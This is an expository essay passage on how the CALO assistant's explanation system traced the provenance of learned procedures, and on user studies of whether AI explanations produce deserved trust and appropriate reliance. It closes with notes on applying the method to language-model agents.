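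The choice of strategy affects whether a user can spot the problem. "Sending the order is the last step in buying your laptop" doesn't reveal it, but "I had the one signature I needed" states the faulty condition, so a user who knows the policy may notice that a signature is missing. A new employee who has never read the policy would probably accept either answer. For purchases and other actions that are hard to reverse, ICEE would do better to state the starting conditions even when the user asks only about the purpose, though this would make some answers longer than people want.

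## Tracing learned knowledge to its sources

An explanation may reveal a faulty procedure, such as one that lets CALO order an expensive laptop with a single signature. The user then needs to know where the procedure came from, because its source affects who can correct it and what else may be wrong.

### What to record about a learned item

The CALO team could build on earlier work at Stanford on explaining answers from the web. *Infrastructure for Web Explanations* (McGuinness and Pinheiro da Silva, 2003) lists what people may need to know about a source before they rely on it: its name, who wrote the original information and any updates, when they did so, how certain the author was, whether a third party considers the source reliable, and whether the source is complete. Completeness matters because a name missing from a staff directory shows that the person does not work there only if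 the directory is complete.

A learned item needs a few more entries, because the assistant has made something new out of what it received. Suppose CALO learned its one-signature rule from an instruction. A useful record might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | A message in CALO's chat window |
| Author and date | The user, 6 March |
| Learning method | Typed instruction |
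| Wording or example | "My manager's signature is enough for laptops" |
| Change | Version 3 of GetApproval required two signatures for laptops over $1,000. Version 4 requires one |

The learning method matters because each method tends to fail differently. An instruction can be ambiguous, as this one is if the user meant only cheap laptops. A demonstration leaves the assistant to guess which features of the example matter. Preferences inferred from someone's choices may reflect one unusual week. Users who see the exact wording can often spot the misunderstanding at once, and they can restore the old version from the entry for the change.

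These entries are useful only if something links them to the item they explain. Zednik, Fox and colleagues describe a case where this link was missing in a paper for the *First International Workshop on the role of Semantic Web in Provenance Management* (2009). Observers at a solar observatory in Hawaii kept a daily log of the weather and the state of the instruments. The images went through several stages of processing, and the finished files contained no reference to the log. A scientist therefore could not find out automatically why an image looked bad, even though an observer had recorded that it was cloudy.

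### Facts, procedures and requests

McGuinness and colleagues distinguish the person who requested a task, the source of the procedure the agent is following, and the sources of the information it used. In the laptop purchase, these might be the user, an SRI engineer and three vendors. A single field marked "source" would be too vague for an assistant that acts.

If the record contained only "Source: J. Smith", the user could not tell whether Smith had asked for the laptop, taught CALO how to buy laptops, or supplied a price. The user would cancel the purchase in the first case, edit the procedure in the second, and look up another price in the third. The three roles also call for different authority. A vendor is a reasonable source for its own prices but should have no say in how many signatures the company requires.

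### Inference Web

ICEE stored and presented this information with an extended version of Inference Web, the Stanford toolset that includes PML. McGuinness and Pinheiro da Silva describe the 2003 version as having a portable format for proofs, a registry, a browser and an explainer for shortening proofs. The explainer was still under development.

The registry describes sources, reasoning programs and languages, so that proofs can refer to these descriptions instead of repeating them. A source may be a person, a team, an organisation, a publication or an ontology (a formal vocabulary for some subject, often with statements about it). To register Stanford's theorem prover JTP, the team made one entry for the program, nine for its basic inference rules, one for its set of axioms and 56 for the individual axioms. Every inference step is supposed to link to the program that produced it, so someone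 who finds a bug in a program could search for the conclusions that depend on it.

The browser uses the structure of a proof to generate follow-up questions about how the program derived each premise. The questions stop at a statement that came directly from a source, which can be too soon for learned knowledge. In a justification for buying a laptop, the source of the statement that approval is a necessary step can be the BuyLaptop procedure, so the questions end there. If CALO learned the procedure, ICEE needs another layer in which the procedure is a conclusion and the user's instruction or demonstration is the source.

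### Why PML became three modules

The original PML put its terms for proofs and sources in one vocabulary. *PML 2* (McGuinness and Pinheiro, 2007) describes splitting that vocabulary into three modules to make it easier to maintain and reuse, and to suit applications that needed different parts. For example, a photo archive may need to record who took each picture but have no proofs to store. With separate modules, its programmers can adopt only the terms for sources.

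| Module | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | People, programs, documents and pieces of information | A staff web page, its author and its last update |
| Justification | How one piece of information led to another | CALO took a phone number from that page by following a certain procedure |
| Trust | How far someone believes a piece of information or trusts a source | The user generally trusts the department's web pages |

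The trust module separates belief in a statement from trust in its source. Both can take a value from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. A user might rate the department's pages 0.8 but rate one phone number listed there 0 after dialling it and reaching a stranger. These ratings are separate from the provenance, so two users can share one record of a page and disagree about its reliability. The module only stores ratings, so a person or another program has to supply them.

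### A wrong phone number

In a hypothetical example, a user teaches CALO on 6 March 2007 to collect contact details from the Web. She opens the staff page of a colleague, Tom Reed, and copies his phone number into her address book. CALO turns this demonstration into a procedure called CollectContact. A week later she asks for the number of another colleague, Ana Costa, and CALO gives her the wrong one, 555-0142.

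A good record of the answer would contain these entries:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Request | From the user, 13 March 2007 at 10.05 |
| Page | A staff page for Ana Costa. Author: the department secretary. Last update: March 2004 |
| Reading | CALO read the page on 13 March 2007 at 10.06 and saved the passage containing the number |
| Procedure | CollectContact, version 1: take the first phone number on the person's page |
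| Origin of the procedure | One demonstration by the user on 6 March 2007, with Tom Reed's page |
| Identity | CALO concluded that the page was about the right Ana Costa because the names matched |

The user can now open the saved passage. If it reads "Ana Costa, Physics. Phone: 555-0142", CALO found the right person and copied the right line, so the page is out of date. The user should get the new number from Costa, correct the address book and perhaps tell the secretary. Teaching CALO a different procedure would be a mistake, because the current one worked on this page.

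Suppose instead that the passage reads "Reception: 555-0142. Ana Costa, direct line: 555-0187". The page is correct, but CALO has generalised badly from the demonstration. Tom Reed's page had only one number, so copying it was consistent with both "take the first number" and "take the person's direct line". CALO learned the first rule, but the user meant the second. She should demonstrate the task again on a page with several numbers, or state the rule in words. She should also check the other contacts that CALO collected with version 1, particularly those from pages with more than one number.

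In a third version, the passage reads "Ana Costa, Chemistry. Phone: 555-0142", but the user's address book already lists a colleague named Ana Costa in Physics. The page is accurate and CALO copied the right line, but its reasoning treated the two people as one because they had the same name, ignoring the conflicting departments. The user can separate them in her records, but a developer will probably have to correct the matching rule.

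| Fault | Evidence in the record | What to correct | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated page | The passage gives this number for the right person | The number, and the page if possible | Other details from the same page |
| Badly generalised procedure | The passage gives a different number as her direct line | CollectContact | Other contacts collected with version 1 |
| Reasoning fault | The passage is about somebody else | The conclusion about identity, and the rule behind it | Other people with matching names |

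CALO's users tended to forgive errors that they could trace to bad data, so a record that led them to blame the page wrongly would leave them trusting CALO too much. This could easily happen if CALO saved only the web address. Suppose the page listed 555-0142 as the reception number when the procedure ran, but the department has since removed that line and left the same number lower on the page as an old number for Costa. A user who opened the current page would blame the secretary and leave the faulty procedure in place. CALO therefore has to save the passage as it was when the procedure ran.

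The date of the page does not prove that the number is old, but it helps the user decide where to look first. If a tenth of the staff change their numbers each year, the chance that a number is wrong after three years is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27.

For a page checked a month ago, the chance is under 1 per cent, so a wrong answer is stronger evidence of a fault in the procedure or the reasoning.

CALO might also have read an old copy of a page that the secretary had since corrected. At the 2009 workshop, Hartig and Zhao proposed recording how someone created a piece of data and how a program later obtained it, including who published it and which service delivered it. If the service delivered an old copy, CALO should fetch the page directly next time. They also suggested attaching a degree of certainty to any quality score that relies on incomplete records. This would be useful for web pages, since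 many give no author or date.

### Combining the sources of a conclusion

CALO's answer depends on the web page, the procedure and the conclusion about identity, so a program has to combine their provenance. Another paper from the workshop, by Schenk, Dividino and Staab, proposes doing this with a separate rule for each kind of information. For two premises *A* and *B* that are both necessary, their examples include

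sources(*A* and *B*) = sources(*A*) ∪ sources(*B*)

and

date(*A* and *B*) = the later of date(*A*) and date(*B*).

The rule for sources is sensible here. If the number came from the staff page and the identity partly from the user's address book, both belong in the list. The rule for dates is less suitable. If the user updated her address book yesterday, the combined answer gets yesterday's date even though the phone number is three years old. Someone looking for stale information would want the earlier date. Schenk and colleagues let the administrator define what such properties mean, which is reasonable because no single date can serve both purposes.

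Their example for sources also takes the union when either premise alone would be enough. Suppose Costa's number appears both on her page and in her email signature. The combined list includes both, but it does not show that the answer would still hold if one turned out to be unreliable. PML can keep this information by storing the two as alternative inference steps for the same conclusion.

### What the team had built by 2007

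ICEE could not yet handle everything in the contact example. In 2007, McGuinness and colleagues reported initial implementations of all the components they described, but with a limited number of explanation strategies. ICEE did handle questions about who had requested a task and where the task's procedure came from.

The team was still adding ways to handle procedures that CALO learned or updated from instruction and demonstration, and was still working on fuller explanations of provenance. ICEE might therefore have identified CollectContact as a learned procedure, but the 2007 account does not establish that it could show a user how one demonstration had led to the wrong rule.

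Glass's 2011 thesis describes a more unified system. By then, ICEE represented and explained provenance and inference in the same way for logical deduction, tasks and machine learning. This is useful because the causes of an error may lie in different parts of the assistant. Tracing Ana Costa's number, for example, involves a demonstration, the procedure learned from it, one run of that procedure, a piece of text and a deduction about identity. If each component kept its own kind of record, the user would have to connect these by hand.

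The thesis also explores how explanations can improve the learning itself. In the contact example, a user who knows only that the number is wrong can do little more than reject it. From that one bad result, CALO might wrongly conclude that it should avoid the department's website. If ICEE explains that CollectContact takes the first number on the page, the user can reply that it should take the direct line. That correction applies to every page with the same problem, but a user who misreads the explanation could replace a good procedure with a bad one.

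### Tracing what GILA learned

In 2007, McGuinness and colleagues were also testing their approach in a new system, which they did not name, under DARPA's Integrated Learning programme. A well-documented later use of PML with machine learning is GILA, a system that learned to resolve conflicts between requests for airspace. McGuinness was one of its many developers.

GILA learned from a small number of demonstrations by an expert. In *An Ensemble Architecture for Learning Complex Problem-Solving Techniques from Demonstration* (2012), Zhang, Shrestha and colleagues describe four components that learned from the same demonstrations in different ways. When GILA had a conflict to resolve, the components posted proposals on a shared blackboard, and a central program chose among them. This process repeated until no conflicts remained or time ran out.

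GILA's logs contained the information needed to trace a solution, but each new problem state came with a list of the solutions so far, without an explicit link to the one that had produced it. This made it hard to find all the problem states that had preceded a given solution. *Towards Usable and Interoperable Workflow Provenance* (Michaelis, Ding and colleagues, 2009) describes adding the links in two stages. First, people who understood the airspace problem mapped the log's terms and structures to terms in PML. Software then used this mapping to generate PML records from the logs. The first stage required expertise but usually had to be done only once.

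The resulting records trace how GILA reached a solution, which is easier than tracing why a component had learned to propose it. How far learned knowledge can be traced back depends on the component. One of the four stores past cases and reuses them on similar problems, so a record could point to the case behind a proposal. Another learns a cost function, a formula that scores possible solutions to approximate the expert's choices. The formula reflects the demonstrations as a whole, so it cannot be traced to any single one.

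The central program also used the cost function to evaluate the other components' proposals. So even when a proposal came from one identifiable case, GILA may have chosen it over the alternatives because of that function, which didn't come from any single case.

### From PML to a web standard

By 2009 several research groups had their own provenance formats, and exchanging records between them was difficult. Michaelis and colleagues took part in a challenge in which 15 groups recorded the same astronomical data process and tried to answer questions using one another's records. The common exchange format, the Open Provenance Model, used "process" for both an operation and a single run of it, whereas PML had separate terms. In CALO, for example, CollectContact is an operation, and Ana Costa's number came from a single run of it. However, PML had no direct way to record that one operation had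 triggered another.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) later produced PROV-O, a shared vocabulary for provenance records. According to its working draft (W3C, 2011), people can use PROV-O directly or extend it with terms for their own field, and its inference rules should let software check the records for consistency.

PML 3.0 is one such extension. In *Provenance Markup Language (PML 3.0)*, Lebo, McCusker and colleagues add what they consider the best parts of PML 2 to PROV-O, and they list Glass as an author of the part on proofs. One addition is the term "antecedent", which means something an activity used and from which its result derives. For example, CollectContact might use both a web page and a setting for how long to wait before giving up, but the phone number derives only from the page, so only the page is an antecedent.

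Several features of PML 3.0 would suit the contact example. It has fields for an item's creation date, last modification and version, and it can identify a passage by the positions of its first and last characters. It can also store text inside the record. Lebo and colleagues say this is useful for learning by instruction, because the record can then include the words the assistant learned from. CALO would still have to save those words when the user typed them.

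### Outputs with no single source

Michaelis and colleagues note that an inference step in PML may be statistical. The record of such a step can identify the model that produced an output, its version and the data behind it. If the model combines many examples, this record may be complete and still not explain a particular output.

Suppose CALO recommends the vendor the user has chosen most often, and the user has bought from vendor A 12 times and vendor B 10 times. The recommendation of vendor A depends on all 22 purchases. The rule for combining sources would list all of them, and the list would be the same for every recommendation until the next purchase.

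One might look for the purchases that made the difference by removing them one at a time. Deleting any single purchase from vendor A leaves 11 against ten, so the recommendation stays the same. By this test, none of the 12 purchases mattered, although together they determined the result. Deleting three of them would change it, but there are

(12 × 11 × 10) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 220

ways to pick the three, and no reason to prefer one set to another. This model is only a count. In a model that fits many numerical values to thousands of examples, the effect of each example can also depend on which others are present, and testing it may require training the model again.

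The user can still use the record to correct the model. If a colleague made five of the purchases from vendor A through a shared account, the user can remove them and CALO can count again. That leaves seven for vendor A and ten for vendor B, so the recommendation changes to vendor B. With version numbers, CALO could also find earlier recommendations that relied on the wrong count. This is similar to finding the other contacts collected with a faulty procedure, except that here the user had to discover the problem in the data without being able to trace it to a single bad source.

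Other tools can describe what a statistical model is doing, for example by showing which features of a laptop most affect the model's recommendation. Provenance instead covers where the recommendation came from. The position paper *Explaining Explaining* argues that machine learning cannot provide the explanations people need in critical work, and proposes assistants with an explicit base of knowledge, supplemented by learned data where appropriate. Such a design would make more of an assistant's reasoning traceable. But GILA also combined explicit rules with learned formulas, and its choice among proposals could still depend on a formula. To decide whether to rely on such a choice, a user needs evidence of how often the formula has been right in similar cases, which a record of its sources does not provide.

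## Testing whether explanations earn deserved trust

CALO's test users believed that explanations would help them trust the assistant. To test this, researchers would have had to give explanations to some users and not to others. Glass and colleagues planned a follow-up study of this kind, but no results appear to have been published.

dblp's *Alyssa Glass*, a page in a database of computer science publications, is current to March 2025. It lists nothing on CALO after 2008 except the 2011 thesis. Glass's later papers are about mobile search and about predicting how engaged people are with intelligent assistants. The abstract of Glass's thesis mentions no comparison of users with and without explanations. The thesis may still contain a small one, or a co-author may have published one separately. But a positive result would have been the best evidence for the whole approach, so it would be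 odd to leave it out of the abstract. SRI's five-year project was also ending at about this time, which may be why the study never appeared.

Evidence on whether explanations work therefore has to come from studies of other systems, and none of those below tested exactly what the CALO team needed to know.

### What a good test would need

Researchers should decide at random who gets explanations. If participants could choose, the more careful ones would probably choose explanations more often, and they would catch more mistakes anyway.

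The assistant also has to make mistakes, and the researchers have to know which results are wrong. If the assistant is always right, they can't distinguish users who judge its results well from users who accept everything.

Trust, understanding and reliance need separate measures. A questionnaire is enough to measure stated trust. To measure understanding, researchers can ask participants to predict what the assistant will do in a new case, because people who feel they understand a program may be mistaken. Measuring appropriate reliance requires two numbers, the share of correct results that users accept and the share of wrong results that they reject.

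A made-up example shows why one measure is not enough. Suppose 300 people, in three groups of 100, each review ten laptop orders, eight correct and two wrong. One group gets no explanations. Another gets reassuring ones, such as "Sending the order is the last step in buying your laptop". The third gets explanations that state the conditions CALO relied on, such as "I had the one signature I needed". As in the earlier example, accepting a correct order saves an hour, accepting a wrong one wastes four, and rejecting an order saves nothing because the user then does the job by hand.

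| Invented results | No explanation | Reassuring explanation | Revealing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Correct orders accepted, out of 800 | 560 | 720 | 680 |
| Wrong orders accepted, out of 200 | 60 | 140 | 20 |
| Right decisions, out of 1,000 | 700 | 780 | 860 |
| Hours saved | 320 | 160 | 600 |

The last row is

hours saved = correct orders accepted − 4 × wrong orders accepted.

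Reassuring explanations halve the time saved compared with no explanation, because users let through more than twice as many bad orders. A researcher who measured only trust would still choose them. Measuring the share of right decisions would also miss the problem, since correct orders outnumber wrong ones by four to one and users therefore decide correctly more often with reassuring explanations than with none. Revealing explanations nearly double the time saved but barely change stated trust.

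A test like this needs far more people than the CALO trial had. Suppose explanations reduce the share of wrong orders that users reject from 70 to 50 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 93 people per group if each person judged one wrong order. Giving each person several wrong orders would reduce the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because someone who carelessly accepts one wrong order is likely to accept others.

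For an assistant that learns, it would also be worth changing a procedure halfway through the trial, improving it in some cases and making it worse in others. Users who get good explanations should rely on the assistant more after an improvement and less after a new fault.

### Trust on a questionnaire

In an experiment that Lim, Dey and Avrahami published in 2009, more than 200 people saw examples of a system's behaviour with different types of explanation, then took a test of how well they understood it. Explanations of why the system had done something led to better understanding and stronger feelings of trust, while explanations of why it had *not* done something else helped understanding less. This supports ICEE's emphasis, since it mostly answered "why" questions. But the reassuring explanations in the invented example also produced stronger feelings of trust, so such feelings don't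 show that the trust is deserved.

The timing of questions about trust also matters. In *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016) asked 15 students and university staff to label passages of an interview transcript with the help of a program called AutoCoder. Each participant labelled the first three passages by hand, then accepted or corrected the program's labels for the rest. One group saw which words and punctuation had led to each label, while the other saw only the labels. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 at regular intervals during the 60- to 90-minute task and again at the end.

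The two groups did not differ significantly in overall trust, but Holliday and colleagues argue that the final ratings don't show how differently trust developed. Trust peaked in the middle and then fell back to its starting level among people who received explanations, while it declined among those who didn't. When giving reasons as they worked, people with explanations talked about how well the program was doing, while those without complained that they could not see how it made its decisions.

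The shift in what people talked about is interesting because trust ought to depend on the program's ability. Someone who lowers their trust after noticing several bad labels is using the program sensibly. But the evidence is thin. The researchers illustrate each pattern with two participants, chosen because their comments were the most illuminating. With seven or eight people in a group, a few unusual individuals could produce either curve. Telling whether trust rose and fell with the quality of the labels would also require comparing the ratings with the program's accuracy at each point.

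### What six weeks with an office system taught people

In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues tested whether people who see a system's inputs every day gradually work out how it operates. They ran the study in a university's human resources department, which is about as close to CALO's setting as the experiments come. They put screens outside four managers' offices, showing on a scale from red to green how interruptible each manager was. A statistical model estimated this from sounds in the office, keyboard and mouse activity, and other data from the manager's computer. The model had learned from three months of hourly reports by the managers.

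Eight people who reported to these managers took part for the full six weeks. In one building, the screen showed the colour and up to three inputs that had contributed most to the current estimate, such as "talking detected", while in the other it showed only the colour. The researchers interviewed everyone once before the screens went up and four times afterwards, asking what they thought the system could sense and how it reached its estimate.

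The extra information made little difference. Participants in both buildings ruled out some of their wrong guesses about the sensors over time, with no significant difference between the groups. People who learned of a new input from the screen had usually forgotten it by the next week's interview, unless the input was audio. Their overall theories of how the system worked hardly changed. One participant in the group that saw the inputs believed throughout that the manager was setting the colour by hand, and took the inputs to be the manager's reasons for choosing that colour.

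That misunderstanding is a problem for anyone designing explanations, because users can fit a true statement into a false theory of how the system works. Tullio and colleagues suggest that their explanations were too low-level, listing inputs without showing how the system combined them or what it had learned in training. ICEE's task explanations do relate a step to a goal and to the conditions for starting and finishing it. The study is therefore stronger evidence against bare lists of sources than against ICEE's justifications.

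However, the researchers tested only eight people, so they could have missed a moderate benefit. They also gave everyone in each of the two buildings the same version of the screen, so they could not separate the effect of the explanations from any other difference between the buildings.

The study recorded some actual decisions as well as opinions. People could fill in a short survey on the screen before going into a manager's office. In only nine of 43 surveys, they said they had relied on the display to decide whether to interrupt. They had good reason to doubt it, because the system could not detect whether the manager was in the room and sometimes showed an absent manager as available. The models agreed with the managers' own reports between 94 and 98 per cent of the time in testing, but those figures did not reflect this problem. Adding a presence sensor would probably have increased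 trust more than any explanation of the existing sensors.

### Conversation and over-reliance

ICEE let people ask follow-up questions, and such a conversation might help them understand the assistant better than a fixed display would. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment with most of the features of a good test. The researchers assigned people to different interfaces, used an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and measured trust, understanding and reliance separately. The analysis covers 306 participants.

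Each participant judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using 11 facts about each. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. One group got the advice without any explanation. A second group had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including which facts had influenced the AI most and what change would have reversed its advice. A third group got the same explanations by choosing questions in a chat window. A fourth group had a chat that also drew attention to the facts they had named as the basis for their own first decision. A fifth group could type any question to a chat assistant that ran on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI.

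Because participants committed themselves before seeing the advice, the researchers could separate useful reliance from harmful reliance. They used two scores:

reliance on the AI = (wrong first decisions that the user corrected by following the AI) / (wrong first decisions where the AI was right)

self-reliance = (right first decisions that the user kept against the AI's advice) / (right first decisions where the AI was wrong)

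A perfect judge would score 1 on both. The results were as follows:

| Explanation | Reliance on the AI when it was right | Self-reliance when it was wrong | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 34 min |
| Chat with set questions | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 52 min |
| Chat that used the person's own criteria | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 45 min |
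| Chat with a language model | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 min |

Every kind of explanation significantly reduced self-reliance. People who had been right were much more likely to abandon their answer for the AI's wrong one. The language model had the worst score, significantly below the dashboard's. The gain on the other side is less secure, since only the chat with set questions significantly increased reliance on the AI when it was right. There was no significant difference in final accuracy. (The two reliance scores are averages of individual participants' scores, so they do not translate directly into shares of all decisions.)

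He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which they feel they understand something better than they do. Their abstract reports that conversation improved understanding, but the planned test found no significant difference in understanding between the dashboard and the two rule-based chats. An objective measure compared the facts people considered most important with those that most influenced the AI. On this measure, the language-model group did significantly worse than the other groups given explanations, despite spending the most time with theirs. The measure is imperfect, because someone can know exactly which facts most influence the AI and disagree about their importance.

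This may not be over-reliance. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time and every group scored below that, so a participant who accepted all of its advice would have beaten the average in any group. Accepting more advice may be sensible for people who cannot tell good advice from bad. But the explanations were supposed to help them tell the difference. If explanations only persuade people to accept more advice, a notice saying that the program is right more often than they are would be simpler and take far less time than 62 minutes.

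How far the result applies to CALO depends on what users can check in an explanation. In the loan task, an explanation might show that the applicant's credit history influenced the AI most, but a layperson has no obvious way to tell whether that was a mistake for that applicant. An office worker who knows the company's policy, however, can see that one signature is too few for an expensive laptop. Tullio and colleagues cite a study by Suermondt and Cooper in which doctors using a medical expert system made fewer mistakes when it explained its diagnoses. Doctors know enough to judge a medical explanation. Explanations may well help people who can find the flaws in them but mislead people who can't.

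The experiment also required participants in the chat groups to view at least two explanations before finishing, whereas ICEE's users could ask for one when something puzzled them. Reading explanations on demand might have a different effect, perhaps because people would ask mainly about doubtful results. The researchers added the language-model group as a follow-up to their registered plan, so the comparison with that group is a little weaker than the others.

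### When the action is right and the explanation is wrong

An explanation system can make its own mistakes. If ICEE relies on a stale snapshot, for example, it may give the user a false account of something CALO did properly.

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied this kind of error with simulated self-driving cars. Their 232 participants watched videos of 10 to 30 seconds in which a car handled situations such as a pedestrian crossing or a vehicle cutting in. Each person saw nine scenarios three times, with the same correct driving but a different explanation each time. For example, the car might say accurately that it was braking for a pedestrian, give the wrong reason by saying it was braking for a cyclist, or get both the action and the reason wrong by saying it was merging right because of a cyclist.

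| Average rating, from 0 to 10 | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Participants also chose whether they would rely on the car or take control themselves in the same situation. About 37 per cent would rely on it after an accurate explanation, 24 per cent after a wrong reason and 16 per cent after a wrong action and reason. All differences between versions were highly significant.

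Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people rated the driving lower when only the words had changed. But the lower ratings may be reasonable, because a car that describes a pedestrian as a cyclist may have misidentified the pedestrian, and that could matter at the next crossing. Confidence in the driving fell by about another half point when the car falsely described an action that would have caused an accident if the car had taken it.

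A wrong explanation gives users good reason to trust CALO's future actions less if the same faulty perception feeds both the explanation and the program that acts. But if a separate component has reported an old state, users lose confidence in a program that is working correctly. Either could have happened because ICEE ran outside CALO's task manager, and users would have found it hard to tell which had. Putting a time on each explanation ("as of 11.00, the form was unsigned") would make outdated ones easier to recognise.

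The study did not include a version without explanations, so it can't show whether even accurate explanations were better than none. Every participant also saw all three versions of a scenario, which makes the errors stand out more than they would on an ordinary drive. The participants were young, with an average age of 23.6, and many may have been students taking part for course credit.

These drivers quickly lost confidence because of errors, while the loan judges followed a program even when it was wrong. The likely reason is that anyone can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist, but few people can see that a loan assessment is wrong. An office assistant would make both kinds of error. A user will notice if CALO confuses two colleagues they know well, but will probably not notice a slightly outdated price. So users could easily distrust CALO for small, visible errors and trust it despite larger,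 hidden ones.

### Would people check, once they could?

Many CALO users expected that knowing the sources of its results would let them trust those results with little further checking. Yet even when they trusted CALO, they wanted to be able to check what it did and override it.

On a charitable reading, the two statements are compatible. Looking at a source is itself a check, and it replaces a longer one. A user who sees that a price came from the vendor's own page this morning has already done most of the checking. A user can also want to be able to check everything without wanting to do it every time, just as someone may insist on itemised receipts and read only the large ones. The two statements may also concern different things, with sources mattering for information and overrides for actions such as purchases. The driving study offers some support for treating actions by their stakes.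 Among situations that people rated as equally difficult to drive in, each extra point of perceived danger was associated with a drop of about seven percentage points in the share who would rely on the car.

The less charitable reading is that the participants described how careful they hoped to be in one answer and how they would behave in the other. Once every result came with a respectable source, they would check the source less and less, and eventually stop. The loan experiment makes this plausible, since people given explanations held on to their own correct judgements less. So does a 2012 study by Bunt, Lount and Lauzon of low-cost intelligent systems already in use, in which people kept diaries for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7 per cent of their entries. The University of Manitoba's page for that project, *Explanation Interfaces in Intelligent Interactive Systems*,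 concludes that the usefulness of explanations depends highly on the context and the individual user.

Which reading is right affects how many errors get through. Let *v* be the share of results that the user checks and *d* the chance that a check reveals an error if there is one. If the user checks good and bad results equally often, the share of wrong results that slip through is

1 − *v* × *d*.

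Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user without sources checks 90 per cent of results and finds 60 per cent of the errors in them. The user then misses 46 per cent of all errors. With sources, the user finds 90 per cent of the errors in the results checked, but checks only 40 per cent of results, and so misses 64 per cent of all errors even though each check is more effective. Sources would reduce missed errors only if the user kept checking more than 60 per cent of results.

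Users who check sources less often may have become complacent, or they may be checking selectively. Selective users would look more closely at expensive purchases and unfamiliar sources, where errors are more likely or do more harm, so fewer checks could still prevent most of the damage. A trial could distinguish selective checking from complacency by planting a few errors and recording when people open the sources. People are checking selectively if they open sources mostly for doubtful or expensive results and catch the planted errors, but have become complacent if they open fewer each week regardless of the result and miss the errors.

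The charitable reading fits the participants' own words well enough and may be right for purchases. But for small routine results, the evidence on behaviour suggests complacency, because looking always takes effort and usually brings no benefit on any one occasion.

### Other ways to earn trust

People trust many things without explanations, usually because those things have worked so far, but a record of success builds slowly. If CALO's true success rate is *r*, the chance that it completes *n* independent orders without a mistake is *r*ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 80 per cent or lower at the usual 5 per cent level, a user needs 14 successes in a row, because 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044. To rule out 96 per cent or lower, the point at which checking stopped being worthwhile in the earlier laptop example, the user needs 74. Few office workers buy that many laptops in a career, and the user would have to restart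 at least part of the count whenever CALO revised its procedure.

Reputation helps users judge sooner whether CALO deserves trust, because it pools their experience. If 74 colleagues have each bought one laptop through CALO without trouble, a new user can benefit from all of those purchases. This works for procedures that everyone shares, but less well for what CALO has learned from a particular person, since nobody else has tried that version. Reputation also depends on people reporting failures, and many wouldn't know that an order had broken a company rule.

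An undo function helps in a different way, by making mistakes cheaper. In the laptop example, a wrong order cost four hours, and delegation was worthwhile only if CALO was right more than 80 per cent of the time. Suppose that the user can cancel an order within a day, and that this reduces the cost of a mistake to half an hour. The threshold becomes

0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 1/3.

This improvement does not require an explanation, and it applies even if the assistant is no more reliable than before. But the user still has to notice the mistake before the day is over, and an explanation that states the conditions CALO relied on would help them do so. Some actions, such as sending a confidential email to the wrong person, cannot be undone.

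An explanation may show the user that the assistant has got the order on the screen wrong, whereas a good record or reputation only indicates how often it gets this type of task right. The explanation has this advantage only if users read it and can recognise the fault in it.

Training people before they start using CALO could reduce over-reliance. Chiang and Yin, cited by He and colleagues, found that a tutorial on an AI system's limitations had this effect. A tutorial for CALO might show new users a few wrong orders with their explanations and ask them to find the fault in each. It would have to cover what CALO might learn later as well as what it could already do.

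The developers can also train and test the assistant itself before release. CALO could simulate purchases, so in principle it could have run 74 test orders overnight and repeated them each time it learned a new step. If someone had entered the company's two-signature policy as the right answer, a test order for an expensive laptop would have exposed the mistaken rule that one signature was enough before CALO used it on a real purchase. For a user's own preferences, such as which vendor to favour when two prices are close, often only the user can supply the right answer. Testing those means asking the user to judge imaginary orders, which takes some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

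## Applying the method to agents built on language models

Agents built on language models now do much of the work that CALO was meant to do. A language model is a program that generates text from patterns learned from a very large amount of text. To turn one into an agent, programmers give it software tools, such as a web browser, an email account and a purchasing form, and run it in a loop. The model receives the user's request and a text record of everything that has happened so far. It writes its reasoning, often including a plan, and then a *tool call*, which names a tool and what to do with it. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the record. The loop continues until the model writes that it has finished.

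### Which of CALO's steps carry over

Recording actions is easier than it was for ICEE because every action passes through a tool call, which ordinary software can log without querying the model. The log is enough to answer "What are you doing now?" and much of "What sources did you use?", provided that it includes the pages and messages the agent read.

The agent's reasons for acting are harder to explain. In SPARK, GetApproval had a starting condition that ICEE could look up. An agent built on a language model may have only a sentence in its instructions, such as "get approval before ordering", and a plan it wrote for itself. The model turns that text into a tool call through a calculation over billions of numbers, none of which stands for a condition such as "three quotes from three sources".

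| CALO's step | With a language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Log what the agent does | Carries over, because software runs every tool call |
| Name the sources | Carries over for what the agent read, but not for which parts influenced it |
| Show what remains to be done | Carries over if someone specifies the finished result |
| Read out why a task could start | Does not carry over unless developers add explicit conditions |
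| Trace a learned procedure | Carries over only if the agent's saved notes keep their origins |

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to rebuild the third step. Its system, TaskVM, displays the values the user wants, the values that must not change and the values currently on the screen. If someone postpones a briefing by a day, the calendar entry and the announcement should change, but a flight booking should not. Before TaskVM accepts the agent's report that it has finished, a separate verifier checks fresh screenshots. These checks resemble ICEE's termination conditions, but usefully also cover what the agent must leave alone. However, the verifier also relies on a model, so it can misread a screen.

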